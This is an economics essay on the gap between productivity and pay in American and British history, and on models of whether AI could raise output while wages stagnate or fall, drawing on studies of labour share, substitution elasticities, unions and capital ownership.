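Between 1948 and 1973, output per hour in the American economy rose by 110 per cent, or 3.0 per cent a year. Real hourly pay for production and non-supervisory workers rose by 90 per cent, or 2.6 per cent a year. These workers make up about 80 per cent of private-sector employees, and leaving out managers and executives brings the average closer to typical pay. The yearly rates are averages based on the figures in *The widening productivity-pay gap*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank.

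EPI's figures show pay growing more slowly than productivity even before the 1970s, although EPI describes the two as growing in lock step until then. From 1948 to 1963, pay grew by 2.9 per cent a year and productivity by 3.2 per cent. Over the next ten years, pay grew by 2.1 per cent a year and productivity by 2.7 per cent. The gap between the annual growth rates had doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, though it was easy to miss while pay was still rising fast.

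EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* attributes the shared growth to deliberate policy, including regular increases in the minimum wage, low unemployment and labour laws that helped unions. Union membership peaked in 1953 at 32.5 per cent of non-farm employment. Unions also raised pay for non-members, because other employers paid more to keep unions out. Pencavel cites a study of manufacturing in which non-union workers gained almost as much from high union membership in their industry as union members did.

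Unions better explain how evenly the gains were spread than how large they were. Membership slowly declined as a share of employment after 1953, while pay grew quickly for another twenty years.

Schooling could have both increased growth and spread its gains more widely. More education made workers more productive, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have argued that the supply of educated workers grew faster than employers' demand for them. This limited how much more graduates earned than other workers.

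Low immigration is a weaker explanation. The United States introduced quotas in the 1920s, and the foreign-born share of the population fell from about 15 per cent in 1910 to under 5 per cent in 1970, so employers had fewer newcomers to hire. But pay also grew well between 1870 and 1900, when immigration was heavy, and American-born workers did not gain in the areas that lost the most immigrants in the 1920s.

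Families had also put off buying houses and cars during the Depression and the war, and their catch-up spending increased the demand for labour. This helps explain pay growth in the late 1940s and the 1950s, but it is less convincing for the years after 1963, when pay was still growing by over 2 per cent a year.

### How large is the gap since 1980?

From 1980 to 2019, output per hour in the whole economy rose by 73 per cent, or 1.4 per cent a year, while the pay of production and non-supervisory workers rose by 27 per cent, or 0.6 per cent a year. From 1980 to 1995, pay did not grow while productivity rose by 19 per cent, which makes those years a closer parallel to Engels' pause than the period as a whole. By the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 15 per cent above its 2019 average and pay was 6 per cent above its own.

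The gap is much larger in manufacturing. Pencavel found that productivity there grew by 2.28 per cent a year between 1980 and 2019, while production workers' real hourly pay grew by 0.12 per cent a year. Over those 39 years, output per hour rose by about 140 per cent and pay by 5 per cent. Between 1938 and 1979, productivity had grown only slightly faster, at 2.67 per cent a year, but pay had grown much faster, at 2.29 per cent a year.

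Critics reply that such comparisons exaggerate the gap by mixing unlike measures. Pencavel and EPI both include health insurance and other benefits, though critics often complain that such comparisons ignore them. The choice of sector matters more, since the gap is 2.2 points a year in manufacturing and 0.8 in the whole economy.

The choice of price index also affects measured pay growth. Pencavel measures pay against consumer prices, which have risen faster than producer prices. When he used producer prices instead, for 1987 to 2019, his results implied that manufacturing pay grew by roughly 0.5 per cent a year, several times faster than 0.12 per cent but still far below productivity growth.

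Whether pay has kept up with productivity depends most on which workers are counted. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Understanding Trends in Worker Pay over the Past 50 Years* (2024), Scott Winship concludes that American pay has tracked productivity for at least 95 years. His comparison covers all employees of non-farm businesses, including executives, according to Conversable Economist's *Has Worker Pay Kept Up with Productivity Growth* (2024). Winship agrees that the median worker's pay has fallen behind productivity since the early 1970s. American Compass, a conservative think tank he had criticised, replied that he was making its own argument.

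EPI and Winship therefore disagree mainly about causes. EPI blames weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and other policy choices. Winship points to growing differences in productivity between workers, the shift from industry to services, and the loss of a premium that men once earned as sole breadwinners. National Review's *Compensation and Productivity in Historical Context* reports his earlier argument that pay outran productivity when unions were strongest and that the later gap was a correction. Pencavel's manufacturing figures do not support this, since wages lagged productivity by 0.4 points a year between 1938 and 1979.

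Winship's claim about average pay is also hard to reconcile exactly with the fall in labour's share of national income. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, finds that the share has fallen by about 7 percentage points since the Second World War. If it fell from 65 to 58 per cent, average pay would be 11 per cent lower than with a constant share. Over 75 years, that gap grows by only about 0.15 per cent a year, so pay and productivity could look almost identical on a chart while workers lost 7 per cent of national income. The share has continued to fall, and Indeed Hiring Lab reports that in non-farm business it was 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

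Between 1980 and 2019 typical workers' pay fell by 27 per cent relative to productivity, and the 11 per cent fall in the labour share explains only part of this. Most of the rest comes from higher earners' pay growing faster than everyone else's and from the difference between consumer and producer prices. Karabarbounis thinks technology, including automation and cheaper capital goods, is the most likely reason the labour share fell, but acknowledges that many economists disagree.

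### Do pay and productivity still move together?

A wide gap does not prove that productivity has stopped raising pay. Pencavel tested the connection with yearly changes in manufacturing from 1898 to 2019, using the equation

change in real pay = constant + a × change in productivity.

Pencavel estimated that, over the 122 years, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.08 points of pay growth, with a standard error of 0.07. Changes in productivity accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in pay growth.

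He then allowed for the business cycle, a long-term trend and the year 1934, when federal codes cut working hours without cutting weekly pay. The estimate of a fell to about zero. Real wages tended to rise in booms, by 0.7 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in factory output. The 1934 codes raised hourly pay by 13 per cent.

Union growth predicted pay better than productivity did. If the unionised share of workers grew by a tenth, say from 20 to 22 per cent, real wages rose by about 0.9 per cent. Pencavel also divided the years since 1900 into eight 15-year periods. Across those periods, pay growth had a correlation of 0.74 with union growth but only 0.37 with productivity growth, though eight observations are very few.

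Pencavel suggests that the decline of unions helps to explain why pay stagnated after 1980, but his own estimate implies a modest effect. The unionised share grew by an average of 0.5 per cent a year from 1938 to 1979 and shrank by 2.9 per cent a year from 1980 to 2019. Multiplying the difference by his coefficient gives

3.4 × 0.086 = 0.3 points a year,

about an eighth of the slowdown in pay growth. For 1980 to 2019 alone, he found no positive relationship between unions and pay, perhaps because membership fell in nearly every year.

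Yearly changes can miss a link between pay and productivity because employers may take several years to adjust pay. Pencavel also included the previous year's productivity, but that would not capture a slower response. Real hourly pay in manufacturing rose about sevenfold between 1898 and 2019. Employers could not have paid for that by accepting lower profits, so rising output per hour must have made most of it possible.

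The yearly link is actually clearer in the recent period, when the gap was widest. For 1980 to 2019, a was 0.278 and the constant was −0.582. With average productivity growth of 2.25 per cent, the equation gives

−0.582 + 0.278 × 2.25 = 0.04 per cent a year.

Productivity growth went with about 0.6 points of pay growth a year, and other influences cancelled nearly all of it.

Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, call this combination *divergence* without *delinkage*. They compare pay to water in a bucket and productivity growth to a hose filling it. If the water level barely rises, either the hose or the bucket is leaking. Turning up the tap may not help if the hose leaks, but it will help if the bucket does.

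One study tested whether pay rises with productivity by averaging changes over three years and allowing for unemployment. In the United States, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.5 to 0.7 points more growth in median pay, and 0.3 to 0.9 points more for production and non-supervisory workers. The result depended on the years and price index used. In Canada, the study found a weaker link for average pay and none for median pay, though the Canadian data on median hours were poor.

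Productivity growth was 1.6 percentage points a year lower in 1980–2019 than in the postwar period, and pay growth was 2.0 points lower. By these estimates, each point of productivity growth comes with 0.3 to 0.9 points of pay growth, so the productivity slowdown explains roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the pay slowdown.

EPI objected to an earlier version of this research by Stansbury and Summers, saying that a small change in the unemployment measure substantially weakened some of the results. A strong economy can also produce such a correlation by raising both productivity and pay. The evidence favours the leaking bucket view, but it does not show that faster productivity growth from every source would raise pay by the same amount. Technology that replaces workers could be an exception.

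### The four cases compared

The table gives growth per year, and the last column shows how much pay would rise in thirty years at the same rate.

| | Output per worker | Real pay | Gap in points | Pay after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870–1900 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0 | +67% |
| Britain, 1780–1840 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4 | +6% |
| United States, 1948–1973 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.4 | +116% |
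| United States, 1980–2019 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8 | +20% |
| US manufacturing only, 1980–2019 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.2 | +4% |

The figures after 1945 are for output and pay per hour, while the earlier ones are mostly per worker. The pay figures cover factory workers for 1870–1900 and manual workers for Britain. The lowest estimate of American wage growth between 1870 and 1900, 1.3 per cent a year, would give that period a gap of 0.4 points as well. Only the period since 1980 has a gap clearly different in size from the others.

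Britain differed from the two earlier American cases in its slower growth. A gap of 0.4 points is most of the gain when output per worker grows by 0.6 per cent a year, but only a small part when it grows by 3 per cent. Capital in Britain also grew too slowly to equip a rising number of more productive workers, whereas American factories added machinery very quickly in the 1880s.

The years since 1980 differ from the postwar decades in how unequally pay has grown among workers. Labour's share of income fell somewhat, but typical pay has lagged behind productivity mostly for other reasons, above all because high salaries grew faster.

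Wages can grow without strong unions or low immigration. The United States had neither from 1870 to 1900, yet pay rose substantially, as it did in the postwar period, when the country had both. Either condition may still have helped. Four cases cannot isolate a cause, because too many things changed at once. After the 1970s, for instance, productivity growth slowed, unions shrank, immigration rose and computers spread within the same few decades.

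## Could AI raise output without raising wages?

AI could raise output without raising wages, but most standard models produce that result only under certain conditions. The average wage falls if AI replaces people very easily and other investment does not keep up, or if AI competes with people for scarce land, energy or capital. Labour's share of income falls much more easily, and it can fall while wages are rising.

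### AI as a partial substitute for labour

Suppose the economy produces its output, Y, with the formula

Y = K^α × X^(1−α).

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings, vehicles and machine tools, and α is its share of income, about a third. X is the total work that people and AI do between them:

X = (L^ρ + M^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L is human labour, M is the work of AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use σ per cent more of it per worker. With σ = 2, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of AI leads firms to use about 20 per cent more AI per worker. At σ = 1, the extra use just offsets the lower price, so firms divide their spending between people and AI as before. As σ approaches infinity, the two become perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper.

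AI's share of X is s = M^ρ ÷ (L^ρ + M^ρ), which is also the fraction of the payments for X that goes to AI's owners. Suppose s is 0.2 and AI grows by 10 per cent while labour and ordinary capital stay the same. X then rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent, and output rises by two-thirds of that, or 1.33 per cent.

In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. Differentiating the two formulas gives

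wage = (1 − α) × (K ÷ X)^α × (X ÷ L)^(1/σ).

More AI raises X, which pushes the wage in both directions. In a building firm, AI that draws up plans makes site engineers more valuable, because they have more plans to carry out. That is the last term, and it rises by 2 ÷ σ per cent. But everyone still has to share the same cranes, so the middle term falls by 2 × α, or 0.67 per cent. Together,

change in wage = s × (1/σ − α) × change in AI.

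At σ = 2 the wage rises by 1.00 − 0.67 = 0.33 per cent. At σ = 4 it falls by 0.17 per cent, although output rises by 1.33 per cent in both cases. The wage falls when σ exceeds 1/α, which is 3 here.

The labour share changes by the difference between wage growth and output growth, since the number of workers is fixed:

change in labour share = s × (1/σ − 1) × change in AI.

More AI lowers labour's share of output whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, exceeds 1. At σ = 2, 10 per cent more AI lowers the price of AI relative to labour by only 5 per cent, so the income of AI's owners rises relative to that of workers. The labour share falls from 53.3 to about 52.8 per cent of output. For any σ between 1 and 3, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

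### When other investment catches up

Ordinary capital has become scarcer relative to the work that needs it, so it earns a higher return. Investors respond by building more cranes, and they stop when the return is back where it started. For that, K has to grow as fast as X, by 2 per cent. K ÷ X is then unchanged and only the last term of the wage formula moves:

change in wage = (s ÷ σ) × change in AI.

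This is never negative. The table shows both cases for 10 per cent more AI, in per cent.

| σ | Wage, other capital fixed | Wage, other capital adjusted | Labour share, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.33 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| 4 | −0.17 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| Perfect substitutes | −0.67 | 0 | −2.00 |

Larger changes require the full formulas, because s rises as AI grows. If AI grows tenfold and σ is 4, output rises by 79 per cent with other capital fixed, while the wage falls by 7 per cent. Once other capital has caught up, output is 139 per cent and the wage 24 per cent above their starting levels. The labour share falls from 53 to 28 per cent.

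The catch-up can take a long time because ordinary capital also has to grow by 139 per cent. Ordinary capital may shrink at first if savers invest in data centres instead of cranes. In the worked example, a 1 per cent fall in ordinary capital would cancel the wage gain at σ = 2.

Investors may also stop adding capital before the return falls to its old level. If AI projects pay well, nobody will finance a crane that pays less. In this model, each 1 per cent rise in the return that investors require lowers the wage by α ÷ (1 − α) per cent, or half a per cent. A rise from 10.0 to 10.2 per cent, which is a 2 per cent increase, would therefore wipe out the 1 per cent long-run wage gain at σ = 2. The result that wages never fall depends on AI not raising the cost of finance.

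### Land and energy

Investors can build more cranes but not more land. Suppose land and other natural resources receive a fixed share of income, γ, and their quantity cannot grow. After ordinary capital has adjusted, the effect on the wage becomes

change in wage = s × (1/σ − γ ÷ (1 − α)) × change in AI.

If γ is 5 per cent, the second term in the bracket is 0.075. Ten per cent more AI then raises the wage by 0.35 per cent instead of 0.50 per cent when σ = 4, and lowers it when σ exceeds about 13. If γ is 10 per cent, the wage falls once σ exceeds about 7. With perfect substitutes, more AI lowers the wage if there is any fixed resource.

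The 5 per cent figure is roughly the upper limit of current estimates. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, put the natural resource share below 5 per cent and found no clear upward trend. They also note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth. But a fixed share is an assumption. If machines could not economise on energy at all, energy owners would take a growing share of income as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually stop.

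### Two estimates from 2026

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) uses the same production function within a larger model, where households also decide how much to save and how many children to have. It sets σ at 2, α at 0.33 and AI's share at 0.206. With other capital and working hours fixed, 10 per cent more AI raises output by 1.38 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, and lowers the labour share by 1.03 per cent. When households and investors can respond to a temporary improvement in AI, money moves out of ordinary capital at first. The wage still rises, but only about a quarter as much as output.

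Yango considers σ = 2 a cautious choice, although most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find elasticities of 0.4 to 0.7, and the highest Yango cites is about 1.3. Those studies cover capital in general, much of which needs people to operate it. Direct estimates for AI are scarce, but software that can do a clerk's whole job could be a far closer substitute for the clerk than a lorry is for its driver.

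The same studies also weaken the short-run result. The formula K^α × X^(1−α) assumes an elasticity of 1 between ordinary capital and work. Yango shows that, more generally, the wage falls when σ exceeds that elasticity divided by ordinary capital's share of income. An elasticity of 0.4 to 0.7 would lower the threshold from 3 to between 1.2 and 2.1, so the wage would fall at σ = 2 for most of that range. The long-run formula, s ÷ σ, does not depend on this elasticity, as long as investors restore the old return.

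The labour share can fall while the average wage rises, if output per hour grows enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, under competition and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Where capital is plentiful, leaving too many tasks to people wastes capital and holds wages down.

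They then estimated the effect for the United States and eleven other rich countries, and concluded that the labour share in all twelve was above the level that would maximise wages. In the American data for 1954 to 2019, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share goes with a 2.4 per cent rise in the wage. If output is $100 an hour and the labour share is 60 per cent, the wage is $60. If the share then falls to 59.4 per cent, the wage rises to $61.44, which requires output of about $103.40 an hour. By their calculation, the falling labour share produced about 16 per cent of American wage growth over those years.

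The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but the estimate is fragile because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars. Counting capital in hundreds of dollars, with the other estimates unchanged, would turn the predicted gain into a loss. The choice of units can matter this much because it fixes how much a dollar of capital produces in a newly automated task, which is what one needs to know about AI. If a machine does a task only slightly more cheaply than a person, output barely rises and the displaced worker's loss outweighs that gain.

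Autor and Kausik also limit their conclusion to changes caused by technology or investment. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall with it. Their estimate is for average pay, which has grown much faster than typical pay in the United States since 1980.

### When machines can do every task

With a single σ, people and AI compete to the same degree in every kind of work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead divides production into tasks, as the studies of nineteenth-century factories do. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can. In the paper's model, machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing, and making the final product requires all the tasks.

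Suppose there are 10 units of capital and 1 unit of labour, and machines can do half the tasks. Each automated task gets 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 units of capital, while each human task gets only 2 units of labour. The human tasks limit production, so an extra worker is very valuable. When machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, automated and human tasks get 11 units each. Labour is then no longer scarcer than capital, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. In an example with these quantities, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent, even though some tasks still require people.

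More capital delays the drop. With 20 units of capital instead of 10, labour stays scarce until machines can do 95 per cent of the tasks. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly automation advances relative to investment. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas, with the values from their simulations, to an economy where some tasks always remain for people.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
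|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | None |

Up to 9 per cent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth, because capital accumulates quickly enough to equip the newly automated tasks. Beyond that, investment lags and each further increase hurts workers. The growth rates are only illustrative and come from assuming that a fully automated economy produces half the value of its capital stock every year.

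If AI automates every task, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves many others to people. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year as capital catches up.

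In this model, if the supply of a resource such as minerals or energy is fixed, diminishing returns eventually halt investment while automation continues, so wages fall. When Korinek and Suh assume that the resource receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years, even at the slowest pace of automation in the table. That peak is probably too early, because 10 per cent is at least twice the current share of natural resources.

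### What a replaceable worker earns

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes full automation and asks what would then determine a worker's pay. Machines would need computing power to copy human work, and that power would have other uses. If copying an accountant's work for a year takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40,000 of output, an employer will pay the accountant up to $40,000. The wage stays above zero but stops rising with the economy. If computing power grows a hundredfold, output grows nearly as much while the accountant still earns $40,000, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

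Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before AGI. If 1 per cent of workers left for a zone without AI, they could produce there exactly as they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, their move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as possible from its resources, so total wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones. The argument applies only to total wages, and some workers can still lose heavily.

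This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because the two models measure wage changes from different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has labour and no machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, workers earn the same after full automation as they would in an economy where capital could do nothing. The collapse is a fall from the much higher wages that people earn while machines complement them. Present-day workers already use a great deal of capital, so the wage that Restrepo's model guarantees is well below current pay. People who left for the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for the tractors and land they needed. Restrepo accepts that the argument weakens when resources other than labour and computing power are scarce.

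How wages change also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate every task, they adopt each discovery at once. A group of workers then takes a sudden pay cut when machines become able to do the last task that only those workers could do.

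Tasks that people still do might protect wages, depending on why they haven't been automated. Restrepo expects that some work, such as hospitality and live performance, may never be worth automating. But pay for this work is limited, because customers would switch to a machine if a pianist charged more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace the performance. In Korinek and Suh's model, society can reserve jobs such as judge or priest for people even when machines could do them. Buyers cannot switch, so pay can keep rising if there are enough of these jobs. Restrepo's limit on pay assumes that enough computing power can make up for any preference for a human, which may well be less true of judges than of hotel staff.

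### Competition for capital

People might still earn decent wages even if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) argues that a kilowatt-hour would become very valuable in such a world because it could produce so much, so the robot would not be cheap to run. The common view that nobody would pay people a decent wage is right for a single occupation, where many robots would drive down the price of one service. It need not hold for the whole economy, where robots also add to the supply of everything else.

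Robots that could do all human work would be like a very large wave of immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. If capital grew in proportion, wages would stay the same. If robots were even slightly different from people, wages would rise. Wages would reliably fall only if robots were nearly perfect substitutes for people and a resource such as land was also becoming scarce. For the same reason, Trammell disputes that theory can show wages settling at a low level after full automation. Korinek and Suh's calculation holds one parameter constant while making substitution perfect, but holding a different combination of parameters constant could give almost any wage.

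Trammell is less confident about wages once capital comes in several kinds. Suppose some capital works alone, as in a robot factory, and some equips people. If robot factories start to earn twice as much, investors will move money out of tractors and offices until the remaining ones earn twice as much too. With α at a third, the wage falls by a factor of

2^(−0.5) = 0.71,

or 29 per cent. Human workers' own technology would have to make them 41 per cent more productive to compensate. Trammell and Korinek call such progress "labor-depleting", because workers lose equipment that they would otherwise have had. No fixed resource is necessary for this result. It depends on robots improving much faster than the tools people use.

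All these models assume that competition sets wages. Zamparelli (2026), in *Automation Capital, Income Distribution and Growth with Institutional Wage-Setting*, assumes instead that institutions such as unions set them. In his model, high wages make full automation profitable for owners who plan far ahead, and the wage share falls to zero. A union that cares about jobs as well as pay will accept a low wage to prevent this. Bargaining power therefore helps workers much less when employers can replace them completely.

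### Who owns the capital

When wages are a small part of income, a family's living standard depends mostly on what it owns. Suppose average income per worker is 100, of which 60 is wages. If AI triples average income to 300 while wages stay at 60, wages fall from 60 percent of income to 20 percent.

| Capital, relative to the average | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
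| A tenth | 64 | 84 |
| Average | 100 | 300 |
| Ten times | 460 | 2,460 |

Ownership is very unequal today. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare Gini coefficients, which are 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

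The mix of assets people actually hold would make matters worse. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to make chips or robots. The fastest-growing firms are often private, so most small investors can't buy shares in them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after the transition. In the past, new investment lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which limited the gap. If machines no longer need workers, this correction stops. Small differences in saving or returns then compound. If one of two equal fortunes grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first will be 2.6 times as large after fifty years. They think a progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to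 prevent extreme inequality, and it would need international agreement because capital can move abroad.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates several questions that the essay combines, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital, both of which could change the conclusion. If AI firms receive $30 of every $100 of output but spend $20 replacing worn-out chips, their owners are only $10 better off. Karabarbounis notes that a shift towards computers and software, which lose value quickly, has already lowered the measured labour share in this way.

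Who bears a capital tax depends on how easily machines replace people. While workers still need capital, the tax lowers their wages by discouraging investment. In the worked model, a tax that raised the return investors require from 10 to 11 per cent would lower wages by nearly 5 per cent. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, the tax would not reduce wages, because wages would no longer depend on the amount of capital. But Trammell and Patel acknowledge that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because growth would then come from accumulating capital.

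## Is the late nineteenth century a good guide to AI?

The years from 1870 to 1900 show that rapid mechanisation can raise pay without strong unions or much social spending. They are a weaker guide to AI, because the machines of that time could do only some tasks, and employers still had to compete for people to do the rest. The evidence on AI so far is mixed. Labour's share of American income is at a record low, largely for reasons that predate AI. Young people's job prospects have worsened in some occupations where AI can do much of the work, but there is little sign yet of large job losses overall.

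### How people use the history

Many supporters of AI argue that people have feared every major technology and ended up better off. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history a helpful guide and concludes that technology makes lives better. The Washington Examiner's *AI is going to be wonderful* predicts richer lives and shorter working days, arguing that every earlier advance improved people's lives despite warnings of mass unemployment.

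The strongest part of the argument is its explanation of why the warnings did not come true. When goods get cheaper, buyers spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs that nobody could have predicted. A shoemaker in 1870 could see which of his tasks a factory would take over, but he could not foresee what jobs his children would do. The American record fits this well, since manufacturing employment and real factory pay both rose strongly after 1870 even though each product took far less labour.

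But averages leave out the people who lost. Hired farmhands gained little in those thirty years, and British handloom weavers never recovered their old incomes. A Washington Times opinion piece (2026) that treats AI as inevitable accepts that past progress brought the disparities in wealth and opportunity that critics fear. More fundamentally, past success predicts future success only if its cause is still present. After 1870, growing demand for goods raised demand for workers because nobody could make the goods without them.

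According to MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think technology raises wages only when it creates new tasks or more demand in related industries, and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Most of their evidence comes from Britain, where workers in the early nineteenth century had no legal right to bargain collectively and little political voice, and their pay stagnated while output boomed. They expect AI to have similar effects if firms use it mainly to automate work.

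The American record supports the condition about demand, because growing sales did more than new tasks to keep people in work. The condition about power is harder to reconcile with it, because real wages rose even though unions were small, states sent militias against strikers, and there was no minimum wage or unemployment insurance.

Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that workers' power includes the ability to leave. A labourer on $1.50 a day who can get $1.60 at the next mill has some power over his employer without belonging to a union. The South partly supports this reading. State laws there made it harder for Black workers to leave, and pay stayed well below northern levels, though the laws cannot explain the whole gap.

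On this reading, workers gain from technology when employers have to compete for them. AI could weaken that competition directly. A mill owner in 1890 who lost a machinist to a rival had to find another, whereas a firm that loses an accountant may be able to buy more computing power instead.

A third group argues that whether workers share in productivity gains depends almost entirely on laws and institutions. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, doubts that AI will cause a boom but thinks sharing the gains from one would be the easy part, because the United States did so between 1947 and 1973. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6 per cent today. The Economic Policy Institute (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, also blames policy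 rather than technology for slow wage growth in recent decades.

Baker's best evidence that law matters is that Canada, which has a similar economy, has not had a comparable fall in union membership. This is a good reason to think the American decline was not inevitable, but it does not show that unions keep pay in line with productivity. Greenspon and colleagues found no clear link between pay and productivity for the median Canadian worker.

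Baker also calls the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions, probably the most important cause of their decline. Pay grew quickly for 25 years after Congress passed it, so any effect on wages must have been slow. Wages also roughly kept pace with output before 1900, when unions were small, so weak unions alone cannot explain why typical pay has fallen behind since 1980.

Baker proposes shorter hours as one response to job losses. He points out that 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week contain as much work as 300 million at 20 hours. But a worker on $30 an hour earns $1,200 in a 40-hour week and $600 in a 20-hour week, so hourly pay would have to double to keep weekly pay the same. Shorter hours do not raise hourly pay, but they can spread the gains once it has risen, as they did on a small scale before 1900.

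He also notes that the minimum wage would be close to $28 an hour if it had kept pace with productivity since 1968. That is more than the median worker now earns, and nearly four times the federal minimum of $7.25. An increase that large would give employers a strong reason to use AI where it can do the job. Unions face the same difficulty. Strikes in the 1880s and 1890s failed more often when employers brought in replacements, and AI could be a replacement that doesn't strike.

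### Which tasks machines can do

Factory machinery after 1870 mostly supplied force and repeated movements. People had to feed, guide and repair it, and no machine could read an order or answer a customer's letter.

AI started with this kind of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report that AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. They also cite a test of economically valuable tasks in which AI could match or beat up to 47 per cent of industry professionals. Those figures are already old, and newer systems work as *agents*, which plan a job and carry it out without waiting for instructions at each step.

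Much other work is physical. To take over the whole economy, Kishtainy points out, machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. That protects workers for as long as robots lag behind software, which could be a long time or a short one. So AI may also affect different workers than steam did. Factory methods reduced the need for craft skills and opened jobs to people with little training, whereas today graduates seem more exposed. *El mercado laboral de Estados Unidos invierte la ecuación* (Rivera, 2026) describes an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, in which young Americans without degrees had their lowest unemployment rate since before the 2008 financial crisis, while young graduates were struggling.

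### How fast machines spread

New sources of power spread slowly in the nineteenth century. Electricity supplied very little factory power even in 1900. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain gained little from steam before 1830 because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy.

AI reaches people through computers they already own. In a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 46 per cent of American adults were using language models at work by the middle of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched. But using a tool is a much smaller change than reorganising a business around it. An insurance clerk might save an hour a day by drafting letters with AI, whereas an insurer that redesigns its claims process may no longer need the clerk. Kishtainy expects the full effects to require such reorganisation, though he thinks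 they could come sooner than steam's did, because the benefits of computers arrived much faster than those of steam engines.

Speed matters because workers do better when investment in the equipment they use keeps up with automation, as it seems to have done in American factories in the 1880s. Investment is also booming now, but much of it goes into AI itself. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to $450 billion a year in 2026.

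Buying a server from abroad raises American investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to national output at first. Railway companies, by contrast, had to pay large gangs of men in the United States to lay track. Data centres also need builders, and Roytburg quotes a Chicago manager who said construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres. But the building is only part of a data centre's cost, and the construction work ends when the data centre opens.

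### Who does the new work

A third of the tasks in late nineteenth-century factories had not existed in hand production. People did them because nothing else could. New tasks created by AI may not stay with people for long, since an AI agent that can learn many kinds of office work could learn those too. New work protects wages only where people keep an advantage over AI or where customers insist on a person.

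Some new jobs have appeared. In the summer of 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers about AI for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 per cent had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for it. These are small numbers, roughly 38 and 75 people. Workers also cannot report losing a job that an employer decided not to advertise. Official statistics can miss work that new technologies create, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*.

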